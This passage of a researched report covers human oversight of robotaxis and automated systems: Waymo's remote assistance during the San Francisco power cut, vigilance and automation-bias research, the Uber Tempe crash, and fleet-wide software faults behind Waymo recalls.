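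None of these ratios is a measured fan-out. Fleet counts include cars that are charging or under repair, and Waymo's 70 assistants include the specialists who deal with collisions and towing. The companies also drive in different cities and may give their operators different jobs. WeRide's rise from 10 to 40 is more informative than the gap between WeRide and Waymo because it compares one company with itself. However, WeRide may also have changed where it operates.

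More recent figures show only that Waymo has grown. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, the company's busiest month in the state. Dividing the October fleet by February's 70 assistants would give 57 to 64 cars per assistant, but Waymo may have hired more since then.

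To calculate fan-out, outsiders would need to know how often the cars ask for help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure, and all of them refused to disclose it. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility said they weren't comparable between companies and could mislead. The lack of a common definition does make comparison difficult, because one company might count only the requests a person answers while another counts every request. But a regulator could solve this by defining the measure, and it doesn't justify withholding the figures altogether.

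Waymo's published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often its cars request help. At 4 million miles a week, the cars drive about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If every request took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, each could answer 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The actual interval could be close to that or as long as 300 miles. Cruise, a former competitor, averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, according to a 2023 news report that Hickert and colleagues cite.

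Waymo told Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day so that it can schedule enough staff. Such forecasts work well for a Friday evening or a football match, but are less useful for an event that the company has never experienced at its current size.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went out across the city, and officials advised residents to stay at home.

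Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before anyone replies, but for this one they wait for the assistant's reply.

Waymo and the city later gave the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), separate accounts of that day. The table combines Waymo's filing (2026) with the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

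| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights have already failed, and Waymo's cars cross without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
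| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire engine, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in situations that the regulator's definition treats as needing outside help. Waymo reported that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. It also pointed out that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so the number caused by dark signals is unknown.

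The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

SFMTA, the city's transport agency, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

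The same event also overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

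Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* said that the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation had created a backlog. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The daily total of crossings alone probably didn't overwhelm the team, which supports the emphasis on concentration. If all 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, and each had needed a 90-second answer, they would have kept about 30 assistants busy. Waymo had 70 on duty in February, though they also served its other cities.

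Other problems may have contributed. A Waymo spokesperson told reporters that the power cut had also affected local connectivity and delayed some confirmations, according to Lightsource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*, a repost of a San Francisco Standard article. The January filing lists only the volume of requests as a cause. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo might have managed the queue badly. He reasoned that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car's request separately. Waymo hasn't published the request logs that could test this.

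Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, also questioned how to classify the cars. A level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without a person. He argues that level 3 may be a better description if the car stops and waits in an active traffic lane when a human driver wouldn't.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The timing at least partly supports him, since Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service after requests surged, and the worst period for the city came afterwards. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said the company had held off because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco.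 That is a reason to let current trips finish, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new ones sooner.

Cummings, now at George Mason University, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's lawyer told a judge on 9 January that the number of times its cars had stopped was confidential, according to the transcript of CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). He also described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as "of short duration", and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes him as saying there had been a "small number of instances". Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later, and the city's report of the ambulance delay followed in February. At the March hearing,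 Waymo still declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond, according to SFCTA.

Waymo has announced changes that address both the number of requests and how staff handle them. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they request fewer confirmations. An automatic alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act before the backlog grows. Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems and given its hotline staff more training.

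Reducing requests is probably the most effective of these measures, because it doesn't depend on finding dozens of extra assistants within minutes. But it also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often an assistant would have corrected the car's decision. Markey's office asked Waymo what share of requests led a person to change a car's plan, but the company withheld the figure.

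Another option is to put fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. In the earlier example, 30 operators could handle three requests per robot each hour if only 400 robots were working. The company would have to recognise the event early enough to withdraw the other 600 before they stopped in the street.

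San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and prepare to bring in many more workers in emergencies. SFMTA asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, where needed, on the road.

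## Why people who only monitor step in late or wrongly

More staff would have shortened Waymo's queue, but even quick answers can be wrong. People step in late or wrongly when they get too many requests, and also when they have almost nothing to do except watch a machine that nearly always works.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

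Automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. An operator who controls a process by hand all day practises the movements, learns how the process responds and knows what state it is in, but one who only watches gets little of this. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Better automation makes takeovers rarer, so operators get even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

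Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a wheel bearing on the grocery robot starts to seize. The motor controller adds power to hold the commanded speed, so the supervisor's screen looks normal until the motor reaches its limit and the robot stops halfway across a road. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual compensation like this and to fail obviously.

She also thought that nobody could properly check a computer that decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found that these problems persisted in three areas of technology.

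Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data of its own. Other researchers have tested its parts separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Falling vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer made a double jump twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, and they had to report each one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose slightly for the rest of the two-hour session.

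Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work for her claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Detection declined in his results, but people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. Someone who missed failures at that rate would be useful as a backup but poor as the only safeguard.

People can also check a machine less when it performs consistently, which researchers call complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simple aircraft simulation while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, so competing tasks were part of the reason they missed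 failures.

Better software can reduce accidents even if people watch it less carefully. Suppose a robot makes 100 dangerous errors a year and the person monitoring it catches 80, leaving 20 that cause accidents. An update cuts the errors to 20, but the person now trusts the robot and catches only 6, leaving 14 accidents. Errors have fallen by 80%, but accidents have fallen by only 30%. A company that assumed the person would still catch 80% of errors would expect 4 accidents.

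### Loss of situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the machine, what those surroundings mean and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in a simulated car-navigation task. Participants had to choose between routes, and an expert system provided one of five levels of automation: none, a recommendation, action with the person's consent, action unless the person objected, and full automation. The system then failed, and participants had to decide by themselves.

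After the failure, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They could still report basic facts about the situation but understood less of what those facts meant. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm, which suggests that taking part in decisions helps people understand them. The task involved choosing a route on a screen, so it didn't measure how quickly someone could take hold of a steering wheel.

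In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These harms were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. For the grocery robot, highlighting an approaching car on the supervisor's screen would probably do little harm, but letting the robot choose when to cross would leave the supervisor less prepared to step in. Eighteen experiments are a fairly small basis for a general rule, but the finding can help designers decide where to look for problems.

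Researchers have measured the delay most thoroughly in drivers. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of takeover time, the interval between a car's request and the driver's first intervention. The average was about 2.7 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. Drivers responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover.

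Drivers' response times vary even more when they don't need to take over urgently. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 people in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control in such conditions. The median was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading.

Drivers also touch the wheel well before they have full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 36 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 470 metres in 35. Bainbridge described a similar need for time in process plants, where operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

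Most takeover experiments begin with an alarm. A monitor who has to discover the failure without one will usually need longer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make people miss a problem that the machine doesn't report, or follow its bad advice even when they have better evidence.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often students in a flight simulation missed events or followed wrong advice. All the students had instruments that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that flagged events. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The instruments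 gave everyone enough information to avoid these mistakes, though trained pilots might have done better.

The problem also affects professionals who know about it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received correct advice. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which didn't prevent the effect. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the effect.

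### Loss of skill

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was only slightly rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. These results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate too, but support her concern about diagnosis.

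In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

These doctors and pilots had at least learned to work without automation. Bainbridge feared that monitors were relying on skills they had learned from manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Aurora currently gets that experience by retraining former truck operators as remote assistants, but this will be harder once few people have driven the trucks.

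### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself on mapped routes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

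| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It finds an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it |
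| 1.2 | It finds a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left, at 39 miles per hour |

Uber's software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object and didn't recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It also couldn't assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk. Uber trained its human operators to expect this, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

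Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a crash required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second before responding, to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act. If it still couldn't avoid a crash within its limits, it didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact.

Rough arithmetic shows how much that limit mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres from the collision point. The deceleration needed to stop there is

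a = v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Police tests found that the car could average about 9 on that road, so immediate full braking might just have stopped it, not counting the short time that brakes take to build up.

Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, leaving Vasquez as the only safeguard. They switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

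The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her video streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time.

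The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It considered Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so the research on vigilance helps explain why her attention drifted. It doesn't excuse her streaming a show, which broke Uber's ban on phone use.

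Uber could still have predicted that some of its 254 operators in Tempe would stop paying attention. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could put more cars on the road. Supervisors rarely checked the cameras that faced the operators, yet over 11 months they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed the state's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

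Prosecutors charged the car's operator, Vasquez, but not Uber. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a corporation, though the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned that the decision did not exonerate the company (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

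The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said a show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at work messages on another phone. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her "one job and one job only" was to watch the road.

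*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the NTSB calculated that doing so would have given her enough time. The case against her therefore depends on whether a person can do that job reliably for a whole shift, and the experiments suggest that many can't.

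### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistants don't watch a car continuously, so boredom is less of a problem for them, but they have to understand an unfamiliar scene in seconds. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

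Companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice like the assistant's answer. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo gave a weaker assurance, that its software can reject suggestions if it determines that doing so is appropriate.

The Austin case shows why this safeguard can fail. A car can reject advice that its sensors clearly contradict, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. But it requests help because its own assessment is uncertain, so it may have no firm basis for rejecting a bad answer.

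The car could still treat the answer as evidence and keep its own doubts. Let p be the probability it gives to active signals before asking, and let ε be how often an assistant answers such questions wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

If p is 80% and assistants are wrong 5% of the time, this comes to 17%. That is far too high to justify driving past children when the car could wait briefly. It could ask a second person or stay stopped until the bus moves. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an assistant's answer, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

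Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Both are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo has disclosed longer delays and foreign licences only for its overseas staff. The assistant may have inferred from the passing cars that the bus was inactive, but that is speculation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

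The assistant's mistake can't explain the wider pattern. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December to update their software, but the January incidents happened after that. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass in Austin on 25 March.

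### Keeping the monitor engaged

One remedy is to give people enough to do that they stay alert and in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. Adaptive automation goes further by moving tasks between the person and the machine during the work. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy gave volunteers ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session. Afterwards the volunteers were better at spotting automation failures. This is direct evidence that the method can work within one laboratory session, but the experiment did not test whether it works over months of night shifts.

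The evidence on alerts is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster to requests they can hear or feel, so a good alarm helps when the system detects a problem. But in the Tempe crash, Uber's software didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time. Bainbridge also warned that a mass of flashing lights confuses operators, and asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

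Cameras can check whether someone is looking at the road, but not whether they understand what they see. In a 2018 track test by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, 76 drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then approached an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed even though they were looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but many who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

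After the Tempe crash, Uber put two people in each car again, limited driving shifts to four hours with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said the second person and the camera began to address the company's poor oversight. Nobody has published a measurement of how much they improved operators' reactions.

### Making the robot safe without a monitor

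The alternative is to build a robot that can handle the emergency by itself. Volvo simulated how its own automatic braking would have performed in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the system's design limit for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy on a closed course, which makes the simulation more credible.

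Uber later kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause and let its own software brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. The pause had been there because of false alarms, and Uber reported no increase in them after the change. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash, so it hadn't shown that the change would work at the old speed.

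Bainbridge's rule depends on how much time a failure leaves for a response. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the machine needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. People can take over when they have several minutes to work out what is happening. By that rule, Uber should not have relied on a person for emergency braking. A remote assistant can reasonably decide how a stopped car should get around a closed road, as long as waiting is safe.

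Removing the monitor doesn't guarantee safety either. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

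## How one fault reaches a whole fleet, and what limits it

If the car in Santa Monica did approach the school faster than a careful driver would have, other Waymo cars would probably have done the same, because they run largely the same software. A person's bad driving habit affects one car, but a fault in shared software can lead to a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many machines fail in the same way at about the same time.

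### The same average, a much worse day

Take 1,000 robots that each fail on one day in 1,000. The fleet averages one failure a day, whatever the causes. If the failures are independent, the chance of k failures on a given day is approximately

P(k) = e^(−1) / k!

The fleet then has no failures on 37% of days, one failure on another 37%, and more than five on about one day in 1,700. A crew that can collect five robots a day will almost always keep up.

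If every failure comes from one shared cause, no robots fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The same crew would need 200 days to collect them.

Most fleets have both independent and shared failures. Reliability engineers often describe the mix by the fraction of each machine's failures that have a common cause.

| Failures with a common cause | Average failures a day | Days with no failure | Chance within ten years of a day when all 1,000 fail |
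|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 1 | 41% | 31% |
| All | 1 | 99.9% | 97% |

With a 10% share, ordinary days look almost the same as in a fleet with independent failures. The whole fleet fails at once only every 27 years on average, so a company could go a decade without such a failure and still be exposed to one.

Simultaneous failures matter most when harm grows faster than the number of failures. One stalled robotaxi delays traffic on a street, but hundreds can delay ambulances and overwhelm the staff who would normally free stalled cars, as in San Francisco's power cut. A backup computer running the same program gives no protection against a software fault, because it has the same bug.

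A shared defect usually causes a failure only when something triggers it, so it rarely stops a whole fleet at once. Software that misreads traffic cones does no harm until a car encounters cones. The number of failures depends on how many cars encounter the trigger before someone notices and intervenes.

### Where shared faults come from

One source is a situation outside the operating domain, or one that the designers thought they had covered. Flooding was such a situation for Waymo's cars in 2026. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the company can usually send the remedy to its cars over the air. NHTSA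 recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all affected cars by 20 April, while it worked on a permanent fix. These measures weren't enough, and in May Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

A faulty update can put a new defect into every car within weeks. Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, it changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. This is Waymo's own explanation, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older rule about obstructing buses had not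 caused this behaviour until it was combined with the new predictions, so testing the two parts separately could have missed the fault.

Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and citations only count violations that someone caught. The same violation can also have several causes. For example, the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin came after the fix and had nothing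 to do with obstructing a bus.

Losing a network connection can stop robots whose own software is working. Wired reported in July 2022 that nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis had stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes one night in June, after losing contact with a company server. Each car could still sense its surroundings, but all of them depended on the same connection.

An attacker can exploit software that many robots share. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several humanoid and four-legged robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots used the same built-in encryption key, so anyone who extracted it from one could send commands over Bluetooth to others nearby. An infected robot could then infect its neighbours without the internet. This was a research demonstration, and known attacks on robots have been smaller.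 In 2024, for example, intruders shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American homes. Giving each robot its own key would prevent an attacker who extracts one key from using it on other robots, but an attacker who controls the company's update server could still reach them all.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed after the spring incidents, with press accounts of the autumn filings.

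| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes ramp closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates its software, and cars begin returning to freeways on 25 June |
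| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo limits where its cars may drive, to keep them away from closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed lane |
| 11 November | A California order bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall |

The first recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. For instance, a car might move away from a merging lorry into a coned-off lane that looked empty.

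Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more scope to help. But the slowdown depended on recognising the zone, which was one of the abilities that had failed, so the update would not slow a car that still identified a closed lane as open.

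*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo cars again failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles in October and early November. Waymo imposed limits on 6 November, but more failures followed three days later. It added further limits on 10 and 11 November, by which time all 4,488 cars in the new recall had an interim remedy.

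An order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, took effect on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame after earlier restrictions and fixes had failed to end the problem.

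The DMV also cited a Waymo car that briefly used the shoulder to try to pass a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a driver who has never seen a traffic break can still work out that the police want everyone to stay behind.

The date of the Burlingame incident is uncertain. Potter dates it to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED wrote on 17 November that it happened the previous week, which fits the three entries that Waymo reported for 9 November. The later date seems more likely, which would mean that the entries came after Waymo's new limits.

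Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets too: Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The first recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways, but the second covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, so the newer generation didn't remove the weakness. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and has set no date for lifting the restriction.

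Waymo's two recalls list 24 entries into closed lanes, and 15 of them happened on three days. This clustering suggests that the episodes were not "largely isolated incidents", as Waymo called them. A shared defect with a local trigger would produce such clusters, because each car that reaches a confusing closure is likely to misread it in the same way.

None of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But 11 is a small sample. Even if each entry had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, all 11 would avoid one about 9% of the time.

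### Forgetting a police officer

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, also for 4,488 cars, over a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car recognized the signal to stop and did so. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report to the regulator, describes what is probably the same crash, in Austin at 8 miles per hour with no reported injuries.

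The software stopped applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had a related fault in the Tempe crash. Waymo identified only one collision caused by its defect, but any of its cars could have made the same mistake at any junction with a traffic officer and a passing lorry.

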